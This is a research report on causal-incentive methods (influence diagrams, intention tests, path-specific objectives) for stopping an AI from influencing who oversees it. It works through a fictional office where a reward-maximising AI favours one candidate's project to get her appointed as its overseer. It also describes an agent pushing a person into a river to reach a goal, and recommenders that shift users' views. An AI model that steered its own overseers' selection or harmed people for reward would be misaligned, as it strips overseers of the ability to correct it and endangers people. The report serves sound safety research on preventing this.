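# Causal methods for stopping an AI from influencing who oversees it

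## Overseers, causal models and the example used throughout

AI systems that carry out long tasks answer to overseers, people who can instruct, correct or retrain them, or switch them off. Overseers are eventually replaced, and an AI working inside an organisation can affect who comes next. A project that succeeds with its help improves somebody's reputation, and somebody whose project it neglects may miss a promotion. Causal methods in AI safety are techniques for describing and limiting this kind of influence. A researcher draws a diagram of what affects what, marks a variable that the AI ought not to steer, and scores the AI's actions as if some routes to that variable did not exist. Researchers developed these techniques for other variables, mainly users' preferences and the machinery that computes an AI's reward. It is much less clear whether they also work when the variable is the identity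 of the overseer.

### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person or body entitled to instruct, correct, retrain or shut down an AI. An AI usually has several. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous language-model systems fail, lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user, whose interests may conflict. Developers try to settle such conflicts in advance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the Model Spec (the company's public account of how its models should behave) and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Under an October 2026 revision, explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgment where instructions run out, but still under human oversight. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists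 Anthropic, the businesses that build on its platform, and users. When these disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

Anthropic calls each of these parties a "principal". For convenience, this report instead uses "the principal" for all the overseers together, whose instructions the AI should follow, and "overseer" for any one of them.

Overseers get their posts through hiring, promotion, election to a board or political appointment. Inside a company, the overseer may be a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to hold back a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a site critical of OpenAI's governance, cites the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had slowed other releases. A committee with different members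 might not have requested either delay.

Governments have overseers too, and some of those posts change hands quickly. The US Commerce Department has a small centre, CAISSI, that assesses the safety of new AI models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its director lost the job within days of getting it in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also served as acting director since. NIST (2026) announced the confirmation of its director, Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, in July. CAISSI's staff were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an AI had any part in these changes. But such appointments depend on reputation and on which projects have gone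 well lately, and an AI that supports an office's daily work affects both.

### Why a corrigible AI should not choose them

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by its principal without resistance or manipulation. Corrigibility requires less than obedience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Askell and colleagues allow an AI to object openly and to decline work it finds abhorrent, as long as it does not resist correction through lying, sabotage or escape. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and propose models whose single overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control them.

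The main argument for corrigibility is that it works as insurance against flawed training. A model may come out of training with mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it, and someone outside the model then has to notice and fix the fault. If the model influences who that person is, the insurance is worth much less, especially when the model is flawed. An AI with slightly wrong goals will tend to rate highly the candidates who share its error or are unlikely to look for it. Such an AI could be willing to obey any shutdown order but never receive one, because nobody inclined to give the order would be chosen as its overseer.

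Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, suggests that when people call a system controllable by an overseer, they presumably mean that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system does. This definition is not enough, because an AI that obeys every order from an overseer it helped to install would meet it, even though the AI's earlier actions helped to determine those orders.

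Askell and colleagues hold that an overseer's authority comes from a process. If a group inside Anthropic bypassed the official procedures for deciding how Claude is trained and corrected, its members would stop being legitimate principals, and Claude's priority on supporting oversight would not extend to them. The same document gives three questions for judging whether someone is gaining power legitimately: whether the method is widely recognised as fair, whether the power stays subject to real checks, and whether it all happens in the open. An AI that quietly puts more effort into one candidate's work to get that candidate promoted does badly on fairness and openness.

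Suppose, though, that one candidate would do the job better, and that the AI knows this because it has worked with both. If the AI stays out of the decision, the worse candidate may be appointed. Askell and colleagues accept losses of this kind in general, because nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good. Deference loses a little if they are, and may avert a disaster if they are bad. This reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to appointments, since the AI's opinion of the candidates is one of the judgments that oversight exists to check. The AI can still answer honestly if the appointing board asks it to assess each candidate's work. That is influence by legitimate means, and the board can discount it.

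An AI whose objective is to empower its principal might still try to influence who that principal is. It might reason that a more competent head would make better use of it, and so be more empowered, and that it should therefore help the more competent candidate win. Potham and Harms take the designated principal as given. They leave who is fit for the role to certification programmes and other human institutions, and they list systems with several principals as a topic for later research, but neither topic covers succession.

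### Changing an overseer's mind and changing the overseer

An AI can alter the instructions it will receive next year in two different ways. It can change what the person giving them wants or believes, or it can affect who gives them.

There are established terms for influence on an overseer's mind. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), which applies the economics of principals and agents to AI, distinguishes manipulation, which influences principals towards ends that do not serve their welfare, from deception, which gives them false beliefs. Either can leave a principal unable to monitor the agent reliably or give it useful feedback.

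An AI can change who oversees it without giving anyone false beliefs or altering anyone's preferences. Suppose it does excellent work on one candidate's project, and the board sees that the project succeeded and promotes her. The office now has a new head with different views about how to run the AI, but a test for false beliefs would find nothing. Askell and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for manipulation, which is to be suspicious of any influence the AI would not be comfortable disclosing. That rule would catch an AI that favoured the candidate in order to get her promoted, but not one that produced the same result without that purpose.

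The two also differ in who could consent. Before an AI tries to change a person's preferences, one can ask whether that person, as she is now, would approve. With an appointment, the only consent that counts is that of whoever has the right to appoint, since the candidates will approve or object according to whether they gain or lose. Appointments are easier to handle in one respect, because the name of the office-holder is on record, whereas preferences are hidden and hard to measure.

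The two kinds of influence can occur together. For example, an AI that lied to the board about a candidate would be using deception to change who oversees it.

### Ana, Ben and the oversight office

A small fictional example with illustrative numbers makes the problem precise enough to calculate. An AI supports the staff of an oversight office, whose head can instruct and correct the AI. The head is leaving, and a board will appoint either Ana or Ben as the replacement. Ana and Ben each run a project in the office. For the next few months, the AI can help both projects equally, favour Ana's, or work on Ben's, which is more urgent.

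Each option has a task value, which is what the work itself is worth to the office, and each gives Ana a different chance of the post. After the appointment, the AI keeps working and receives a later reward from the new head's evaluations, which is 10 under Ana and 4 under Ben. The calculation does not depend on why these rewards differ. Ana may be a lenient marker, so the higher reward under her does not imply that she would be the better head.

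Four variables describe the case. X is the AI's action, T the task value, A the appointment variable, which records who the head is, and R the later reward. The arrows X → T, X → A and A → R show direct causes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a series of posts on causal foundations for safe AI, stress that influence runs only forwards along the arrows, while information can run both ways. Wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. Likewise, Ana's appointment is evidence that the AI favoured her project, but appointing her cannot change what the AI did last spring. The action can affect the AI's score by two routes, X → T and X → A → R.

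An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it, and lets everything downstream respond. This differs from observing the value. If a bystander sees the AI working on Ben's project, the explanation may be that the project was already in trouble, which hurts Ben's chances for reasons unconnected with the AI. Observation mixes the effect of that trouble with the effect of the AI's action, while intervening on the action isolates its own effect. An intervention can apply to any variable. Under do(A = Ana), the board installs Ana, and the later reward is 10 whatever the AI has been doing.

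With p(x) for Ana's chance of the post under do(X = x), the expected total for an action is

T(x) + 10 · p(x) + 4 · (1 − p(x)).

| Action | Task value | Ana's chance | Expected later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 6 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Favour Ana's project | 5 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| Work on Ben's project | 7 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.2 |

An AI that simply maximises this total favours Ana, even if it has no liking for her and no plan to escape control. It does so although her project is the least valuable use of its time and the option it ranks last is the most useful to the office. Compared with equal help, favouring Ana loses 1 point of task value but gains 2.4 points of later reward, because it raises her chance of appointment by 0.4 and her appointment is worth 6 points more than Ben's.

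The result doesn't depend on a large gap between the two rewards either. If the gap is d instead of 6, the totals, leaving out a constant that all three actions share, are 6 + 0.5d for equal help, 5 + 0.9d for favouring Ana and 7 + 0.2d for working on Ben's project. Favouring Ana gives the highest total when d is above about 2.9, and working on Ben's project does when d is below that. Equal help never gives the highest total, though it might look like the natural choice for a neutral assistant.

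### Counterfactuals, plain and nested

The totals above are forecasts. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened under a different action in a particular case that already has an outcome. Working it out requires both the table and an account of everything else that contributed to that outcome.

For the board's decision, let a single number L stand for all those other factors, with L equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Ana gets the post whenever L is below her chance under the AI's action. Suppose the AI helped both equally and Ana got the post, so L was below 0.5. Had the AI worked on Ben's project instead, she would have needed L below 0.2. The probability of that, given that L was below 0.5, is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. This is higher than the forecast of 0.2 for the same action because the known result is evidence that the other factors favored Ana.

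The 0.4 depends on the assumption that the other factors would have been the same had the AI acted differently. No trial of the AI's actions could confirm this, because if those factors were drawn afresh for each action, every entry in the table would stay the same but the counterfactual answer would be 0.2. An AI objective that includes a counterfactual therefore depends on the model of the office as well as on data about it.

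A *nested counterfactual* is the outcome if the AI took one action while a single chosen variable came out as it would have under another action. A(x′) is the appointment as it would have gone under action x′. If the AI favours Ana's project but the appointment is A(equal help), the task value is 5, while Ana's chance of being appointed stays at 0.5. The expected later reward is therefore 7 and the total is 12. The ordinary total for favouring Ana was 14.4, so 2.4 of it came from the action's effect on the appointment.

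This combination exists only as a calculation in the model, because in a real office the AI either favours Ana's project or does not. Everitt and colleagues picture the agent's decision as two copies, one that affects the world only through the chosen variable and one that affects it in every other way. Here the copy that affects the appointment is set to "help both equally", and the copy that affects everything else is set to "favour Ana's project".

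## Finding which variables an agent has reason to control

The comparison that showed the AI gaining 2.4 points from influencing the appointment works for any agent and any variable, but it requires numbers that designers usually don't have. Much of the research on agents' incentives is therefore about what designers can conclude from the arrows of a diagram alone.

These conclusions are about optimal behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict what an agent will do without knowing how it works inside. The method rests on the assumption that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

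### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities whose sum it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's start before it chooses. Every other arrow shows a direct cause. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. In the office example, the action X is a decision node, the appointment A is a structure node, and the task value T and the later reward R are utility nodes.

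*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal influence model, which gives every variable in a causal influence diagram its own independent random input with a known probability distribution. Every variable except the decision also has a function that determines its value from its direct causes and its random input. Once the random inputs and the decision are known, all the other variables can be calculated.

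The office already has everything such a model needs. The number L is the random input to A, the rule that compares L with Ana's chance is the function for A, and the two possible rewards give the function for R. (The formal definition allows only finitely many values, so strictly L should move in small steps, say of 0.01.)

The decision node has no function until the agent supplies a policy, a rule that picks an action for each thing the agent might observe. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total utility. The AI in the office observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so its policy is a choice among three actions. The only optimal choice is to favour Ana's project.

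### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only as a means to something else. A similar but older concept from decision analysis, the value of control, covers every variable that the agent would benefit from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and their co-authors object that this includes too much. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it may have no way to make that happen. Their replacement concept counts only influence that an agent can have through its own decision.

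Let W be a variable, x′ an action the agent could have taken, and W(x′) the value W would then have had. Let U be total utility, o whatever the agent observes before choosing, and E* the expectation when the agent follows an optimal policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on W if, for every optimal policy, some x′ gives

E*[U with W set to W(x′) | o] ≠ E*[U | o].

On the left side, the agent behaves optimally, but W takes the value it would have had if the agent had done x′. In the office example, where x′ is equal help, the left side is 12 and the right side is 14.4. Since favouring Ana is the only optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the appointment.

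The formula uses "≠" rather than "<", so the incentive is also present when the agent's influence makes it worse off. Suppose Ben's evaluations are still worth 4 but Ana's are worth only 5. The best action is now to work on Ben's project, with a total of 7 + 4.2 = 11.2. The same work would earn 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 if the appointment went as it would under equal help. The AI loses 0.3 through its effect on the appointment, and accepts the loss because Ben's project is worth more. Under the definition, the AI still has an instrumental control incentive, although it is doing the most useful work available and would slightly prefer Ana to win. The term therefore doesn't always mean that the AI is trying to control the variable.

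Everitt and his co-authors apply the concept to a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system can get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The system can have an instrumental control incentive on the clicks and on the user's later opinions, but not on the user's original opinions. It would benefit from choosing those too, but no post can change them.

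A causal diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable W if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through W.

If there is no such path, then either no chain of arrows leads from the decision to W, or none leads from W to a utility node. In the first case, W is the same whatever the agent does, so setting it to W(x′) changes nothing. In the second, W may change, but total utility stays the same. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal whatever the numbers are, so there is no incentive and the criterion is *sound*.

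If there is a path, at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. In that model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If the agent chooses 1 but W is set to the value it would have had under 0, the later variables on the path copy that 0 and the agent earns 0. The criterion is therefore *complete*, meaning that no other rule based only on the diagram could rule out more cases.

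So an incentive requires a path in the diagram, but it can be absent even when there is one. The office example has the path X → A → R, but if Ana and Ben gave equal rewards, there would be no incentive to control the appointment. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, since it looks the same whether the two rewards differ by 6 points or by 0.06.

### Intention

An instrumental control incentive can exist on a variable that plays no part in the agent's reasons, as when the AI works on Ben's project despite the appointment. Definitions of intention try to identify those reasons. The basic test is whether the agent would still prefer its action if an outcome were going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the process.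 He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money, and destroying the car was a side effect.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this test into a formula. It compares the agent's action, x, with an alternative, x′, that is worth less to the agent. The agent intends to affect W if x′ would be at least as good as x when W is fixed at the value it has under x. In the office example, x is favouring Ana's project and x′ is equal help. If the appointment is fixed as it would be when the AI favours Ana, equal help earns 6 + 9.4 = 15.4, which is more than the 14.4 from favouring her. The AI therefore favours Ana's project in order to affect the appointment. It does not intend to lower the task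 value from 6 to 5, since equal help with a task value of 5 would earn only 12.

When the rewards are 5 and 4, the result is different. The AI works on Ben's project and earns a total of 11.2. If it helped equally but the appointment stayed as it would be if the AI worked on Ben's project, it would earn 6 + 4.2 = 10.2. That is less than 11.2, so the appointment is not the AI's reason for choosing Ben's project. Its reason is the task value, because equal help with a task value of 7 would earn 11.5, which is more than 11.2.

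An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone. Ward et al. describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she got only one of the three. The formal definitions therefore use a smallest set of variables that would make the alternative good enough, and everything in that set counts as intended. The donor also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is never needed in the set, so it does not count as intended.

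Suppose the rewards in the office example are again 10 and 4, but Ana's project is now the best use of the AI's time, with a task value of 8. Favouring Ana earns 17.4. Equal help would earn 15.4 if the appointment were held as it is when the AI favours her, and 15 if the task value were held that way instead. It would earn 17.4 only if both were held, so this rule counts both as intended. Yet the AI would make the same choice if its work had no effect on careers, so a finding of intention doesn't prove that the AI has neglected anyone's interests.

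Whether someone counts as intending an outcome can also depend on which alternative their choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both the pay and the impression if the alternative is having no job, but only the impression if it is another job with the same pay. The choice of alternative makes no difference in the original office example, because working on Ben's project totals 16.4 when the appointment is held fixed, which also exceeds 14.4.

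Carey calls this *additive* intent, because it gives the worse action the better action's influence over W. His *subtractive* version removes that influence from the better action and checks whether it then does no better than the alternative. Favouring Ana earns 12 if the appointment is made as it would be under equal help. Equal help earns 13, so there is subtractive intent too. The two versions always agree in the office example because the total is the sum of task value and later reward. Subtractive intent is closer than additive intent to the instrumental control incentive. Both tests start from the optimal policy and remove its influence, but an incentive requires only that the total change, while intent requires it to fall to the alternative's level or below.

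Intention, in either version, depends on what the agent believes about the world. An AI that does not know that the board looks at project results cannot intend to affect the appointment, even if the true model contains an instrumental control incentive. The graphical criterion is still the same for intention and for the incentive. Each requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, so a designer who removes every such path rules out both.

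#### Testing for intention

Ward and his co-authors also refined the concept from variables to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had required an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy, which led to strange results. Suppose a recommender scores highest when its user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make the user fall asleep. Under their definition, it intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. If the alternative is equal help, the AI in the office intentionally causes Ana's appointment when L is between 0.5 and 0.9, but not when L is below 0.5, because she would have got the post anyway.

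The refined definition comes with a behavioural test, in which an experimenter fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. If the agent always adapts optimally and prefers one policy to another only for a strict gain, the test gives the same results as the definition based on beliefs, and the experimenter needn't know the agent's goals. In the office example, the experimenter could tell the AI that the board has already chosen Ana. Her reward of 10 is then certain, so an AI that had favoured her project to get her appointed should switch to Ben's, which has the highest task value.

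Ward's team tried such tests on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get an ambulance called. Another test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken naively, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to the text's subject.

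The office test has the same weakness. An AI that is told Ana has the post might leave her project simply because it expects her to hand it over. In the case where her project was also the best use of its time, the AI would carry on as before, so fixing only the appointment would miss an intention that the full definition includes. Ward and his co-authors accept that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

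### Impact incentives

An agent can do harm without any reason to. A recommender might show persuasive videos only because the user already likes to click on them, and change the user's preferences all the same. Carey's *impact incentive* covers such side effects as well as deliberate influence. It needs a baseline policy π′ to compare with, a distance δ between values of the variable W, and a threshold c above which a difference counts. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

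E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c.

For the appointment, a natural distance is 1 if the two policies lead to different heads and 0 otherwise. With equal help as the baseline, favouring Ana changes the head whenever L is between 0.5 and 0.9. The expected distance is therefore 0.4, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.4.

Like the earlier counterfactual, the figure of 0.4 depends on an untestable assumption about the board's other factors. If those factors were drawn again for each policy, the figure would be 0.5. For penalties on impact, Carey suggests comparing probability distributions instead. In this example, those are Ana's chances of 0.9 and 0.5, which experiments could in principle measure.

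The graphical criterion is weaker than before because it doesn't require a path from W to the utility. An impact incentive on W is possible if and only if W and at least one utility node both descend from the decision. If W does not descend from the decision, no policy can change it. If no utility node does, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both do, one can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both W and the utility equal it. The optimal choice is then 1, so W differs from its value under a baseline of always choosing 0.

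In the office example, the AI's action affects both task value and the appointment, even if nobody counts the new head's evaluations. If the AI is scored only on task value, there is no causal path from the appointment to its utility, so it has neither an instrumental control incentive on the appointment nor an intention to affect it. It works on Ben's project because that is worth 7, which lowers Ana's chance of being appointed from 0.5 to 0.2.

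| What counts towards the AI's score | Its choice | Instrumental control incentive on the appointment | Intention to affect it | Expected distance from equal help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task value, and a reward of 10 from Ana or 4 from Ben | Ana's project | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Task value, and a reward of 5 from Ana or 4 from Ben | Ben's project | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| Task value only | Ben's project | No | No | 0.3 |

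As long as the AI's work both has value and affects careers, studying the diagram cannot rule out an impact incentive on the appointment. Designers can rule one out only by removing a causal link in the world itself, for example by ensuring that the board never learns how the projects went. For the other two concepts, designers need only change the objective to leave out the path through the appointment. The usual way to limit impact is to penalize distance from a baseline.

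An agent with no impact incentive on a variable may still have an impact on it, because the definition covers only what *every* optimal policy does. Ward and his co-authors describe a recommender that can get a perfect score either by matching the user's tastes or by showing addictive content. If the helpful policy is the baseline, the recommender has no impact incentive on anything, since the baseline is itself optimal, but it may still settle on the addictive content. The choice of baseline also matters in the office example, where an auditor who took favouring Ana's project as normal would find no impact on the appointment.

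### Several decisions

The main results are for an agent that makes a single decision. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, and so can the AI's plan for the months before the appointment. But an AI that makes a new decision every week may have an incentive in one week that depends on what it did in another.

Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. An agent that has set the first digit to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second, but if it has set the first to 8, the second no longer matters. Likewise, if the board will promote Ana only if the AI helped with her project in both of the last two weeks, an AI that didn't help in the first week can't get her promoted by helping in the second.

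One can ask whether an agent has an incentive at one decision for all optimal ways of making its other decisions, or for at least one. One can also drop the requirement that the other decisions be optimal. Carey shows that the diagram can rule out all these versions at once. The designer treats the other decisions as ordinary structure nodes and applies the criterion for a single decision. If the criterion is not met, the agent has no such incentive at that decision, however it makes the others.

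### Which part of the system is the agent?

The other limit is harder to get around because it concerns how one draws the diagram. Carey illustrates it with Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward that follows each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an action affects the next state of the world, and that state affects the reward. If we treat the whole learning system as the agent and the reward as its utility, the path from action to reward runs through the next state, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on that state.

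If the agent is only the component that compares the estimates, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current situation and the action. The next state still depends on the action, but no arrow leads from the next state to the estimate, so the next state is now a side effect. The agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive on it, although the machine is the same and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

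After enough experience, a Q-learner in the oversight office would have estimates equal to the expected totals of the three actions. Its last step is to pick the action with the largest estimate, which is favouring Ana's project. An auditor who drew only that step would find no path through the appointment, even though 2.4 points of the estimate for favouring Ana come from the AI's effect on who is appointed. The impact incentive would still be present in the auditor's diagram, because the appointment and the estimate are both descendants of the action.

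One way to choose between the two diagrams is to check what the system adapts to. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describes agents as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. If the board stops paying attention to project results, a Q-learner that trains under the new arrangement will come to prefer Ben's project, which is evidence that its choice depended on how appointments work. A Q-learner whose estimates are frozen will keep favouring Ana. The choice of diagram therefore depends on whether training counts as part of the agent, and Carey accepts that such methods remain sensitive to these modelling choices. For an AI whose training rewards come from its overseers, the diagram that includes training is safer.

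## Scoring actions as if they could not change a protected variable

Designers may be unable to stop an AI's work from affecting an appointment, but they can change what counts towards its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general method, the path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. Carey describes the agent as choosing while "imagining that it cannot influence" the protected variable. This doesn't require the AI to have any false beliefs. It may correctly predict that favouring Ana's project will get her the post, but that effect no longer adds anything to its score.

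### Delicate states

The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate states*, parts of the world that are both subtle and manipulable, as a person's political beliefs probably are. A state is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, or they may have one that the designers don't trust themselves to write down. The agent may be able to tamper with the system that would penalize it, so even a perfect reward could not be enforced. The law may forbid rewarding the agent for changing the state, as when a trading system would profit from moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law as it stands and leave its political consequences to others. The last reason fits appointments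 well, since choosing between Ana and Ben is the board's job. The first two probably apply too, because a designer with a reliable formula for ranking candidates would have little need for a board to choose between them.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't remove the AI's incentive to influence it. In the office example, the later reward doesn't include who the head is, but the AI still gains by influencing the appointment.

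### From a causal effect to a score

The formula comes from statistics, where researchers often want to know how much of an effect travels by a particular route. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, because people take aspirin for other reasons too, and in different amounts. The manufacturer needs the effect of the drug when each patient takes as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. Pearl calls this the *natural direct effect*:

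E[Y(x, Z(x′))] − E[Y(x′)].

Here Y is the patient's recovery, Z is his aspirin intake, x is taking the drug and x′ is not taking it. The first term is a nested counterfactual, and the second is his recovery without the drug.

Farquhar and colleagues turn this measure of an effect into a quantity for an agent to maximise. In the office, the procedure is as follows.

1. Mark the delicate state, which is the appointment A.
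2. Choose a default action x′, which here is equal help.
3. Work out what value the delicate state would take under the default. Ana would get the post with probability 0.5.
4. Insert that value wherever the delicate state affects something else. The expected later reward becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, whatever the AI does.
5. Score the real action x with the inserted value in place.

The score is therefore E[U(x, A(x′))], which in this example is T(x) + 7.

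| Action | Task value | Later reward with the inserted appointment | Path-specific score | Ana's actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 6 | 7 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Favour Ana's project | 5 | 7 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Work on Ben's project | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the default's 13 points from each score gives natural direct effects of 0, −1 and +1. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the AI's choice.

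Favouring Ana was the best option under the ordinary total and is now the worst. The AI works on Ben's project, which is the most useful thing it can do. It has no instrumental control incentive on the appointment, because the diagram behind its score has no arrow from X to A. But Ana's chance of the post still falls from 0.5 to 0.2, as it does with an AI scored on task value alone.

Any other default would have shifted all three scores by the same amount and left their order unchanged. The default matters once the value of the AI's work depends on who becomes head, and it is then difficult to choose one that suits appointments.

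The inserted appointment is as uncertain as it would have been under the default, so the AI gives equal weight to a future under each head. A cruder method would score every action under do(A = Ana), as if she were certain to win, and the AI would then prepare only for Ana. This corresponds to giving every patient the same dose of aspirin. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, describes an earlier proposal of the same form as the inserted appointment, Taylor's "causal indifference", in which the protected variable is a shutdown instruction. The agent plans for a weighted mix of worlds where the instruction arrives and worlds where it doesn't, and ignores its own effect on the weights.

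Those weights can differ from the real probabilities. Suppose that the AI also has time to write a handover note for one of the candidates. A note for Ana is worth 2.2 if she wins, and a note for Ben is worth 2 if he does. With equal weights, the notes score 1.1 and 1.0, so the AI writes for Ana. But the AI is also working on Ben's project, which lowers Ana's real chance of winning to 0.2, so the notes are actually worth 0.44 and 1.6. The loss should be smaller if the AI decides about the note after the project results are in, because the method can start each new decision from the current state of the world.

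### Stability

Removing an agent's motive for influence makes it safe only if the influence that remains is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, *stability*. A state is stable if influence exerted without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but not for someone who fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

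Their other comparison is with computer security. Making users type "Delete my repo" before a program deletes their files protects them against accidents but not against an intruder, who can type the same words. A path-specific objective is most useful where a system already has this kind of protection but is vulnerable to deliberate attack.

A single case of ordinary behaviour doing harm shows that a state is unstable. Showing that a state is stable is much harder, and Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as an empirical matter of degree. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. Appointments don't obviously have the same protection. In the office example, an AI with no incentive to influence who wins has raised Ben's chance of winning from 50% to 80%.

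### Where the inserted value comes from

The office example has one decision and one appointment. Farquhar and colleagues define the objective for a longer process in which the agent acts repeatedly. At each step, the world consists of a robust part, which is everything the agent may freely influence, and a delicate part, which is the rest. When scoring an action, they assume the agent will afterwards follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

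They then cut the arrows into later delicate states from both the agent's actions and the robust part of the world. The second cut is necessary because the agent can also influence delicate states indirectly, through the robust part. The AI's help changes project results, and the board reads those results, so cutting only the direct arrow from the AI to the appointment would leave this route open. They keep the arrows out of the delicate state, so the AI can still adapt its work to whoever is in post.

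There are three ways to fill in the value of the delicate state once those arrows are gone.

For a *policy baseline*, the designers choose a hypothetical policy they trust, simulate how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed it, and insert the result. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. In the office example, the designers would have to simulate several months of equal help and how the board would respond to it.

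A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state normally changes instead of a policy. If internal candidates like Ana had won about half of such contests, the designers could use 0.5 as her probability of winning.

A *fixed state* uses the delicate state's current value. This is the easiest option, and it is reasonable if the designers can record the state and expect it to change little. In the office, this would mean scoring the AI as if the departing head were going to stay. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI scored throughout by a person's initial preferences can have reason to keep those preferences in place, even if the person would otherwise have outgrown them.

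Whichever option the designers choose, the inserted value must not depend on anything the current action affects, even indirectly. If they inserted the appointment that the AI's actual behaviour would bring about, they would have the ordinary objective again. The value also must not depend on the policy the AI is still learning, because the standard proofs that learning algorithms converge would then not apply.

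### An agent with a person in its way

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a very small environment, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long way round, the ice cream melts and the agent earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and trying to take it while they are there achieves nothing. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short way. The person's position is the delicate state.

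To judge the results, the researchers also calculated a corrected reward that deducts 11 points for barging. The agents did not train on this reward. It represents what the designers really want, which they would be unable to write down in a realistic case.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, makes no errors | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
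| Path-specific, acts at random 10% of the time | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after an accidental barge | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agents used the fixed-state option. While the person is on the path, these agents score every plan as if the person will stay there, so a plan to barge and then take the short way earns nothing from the short way.

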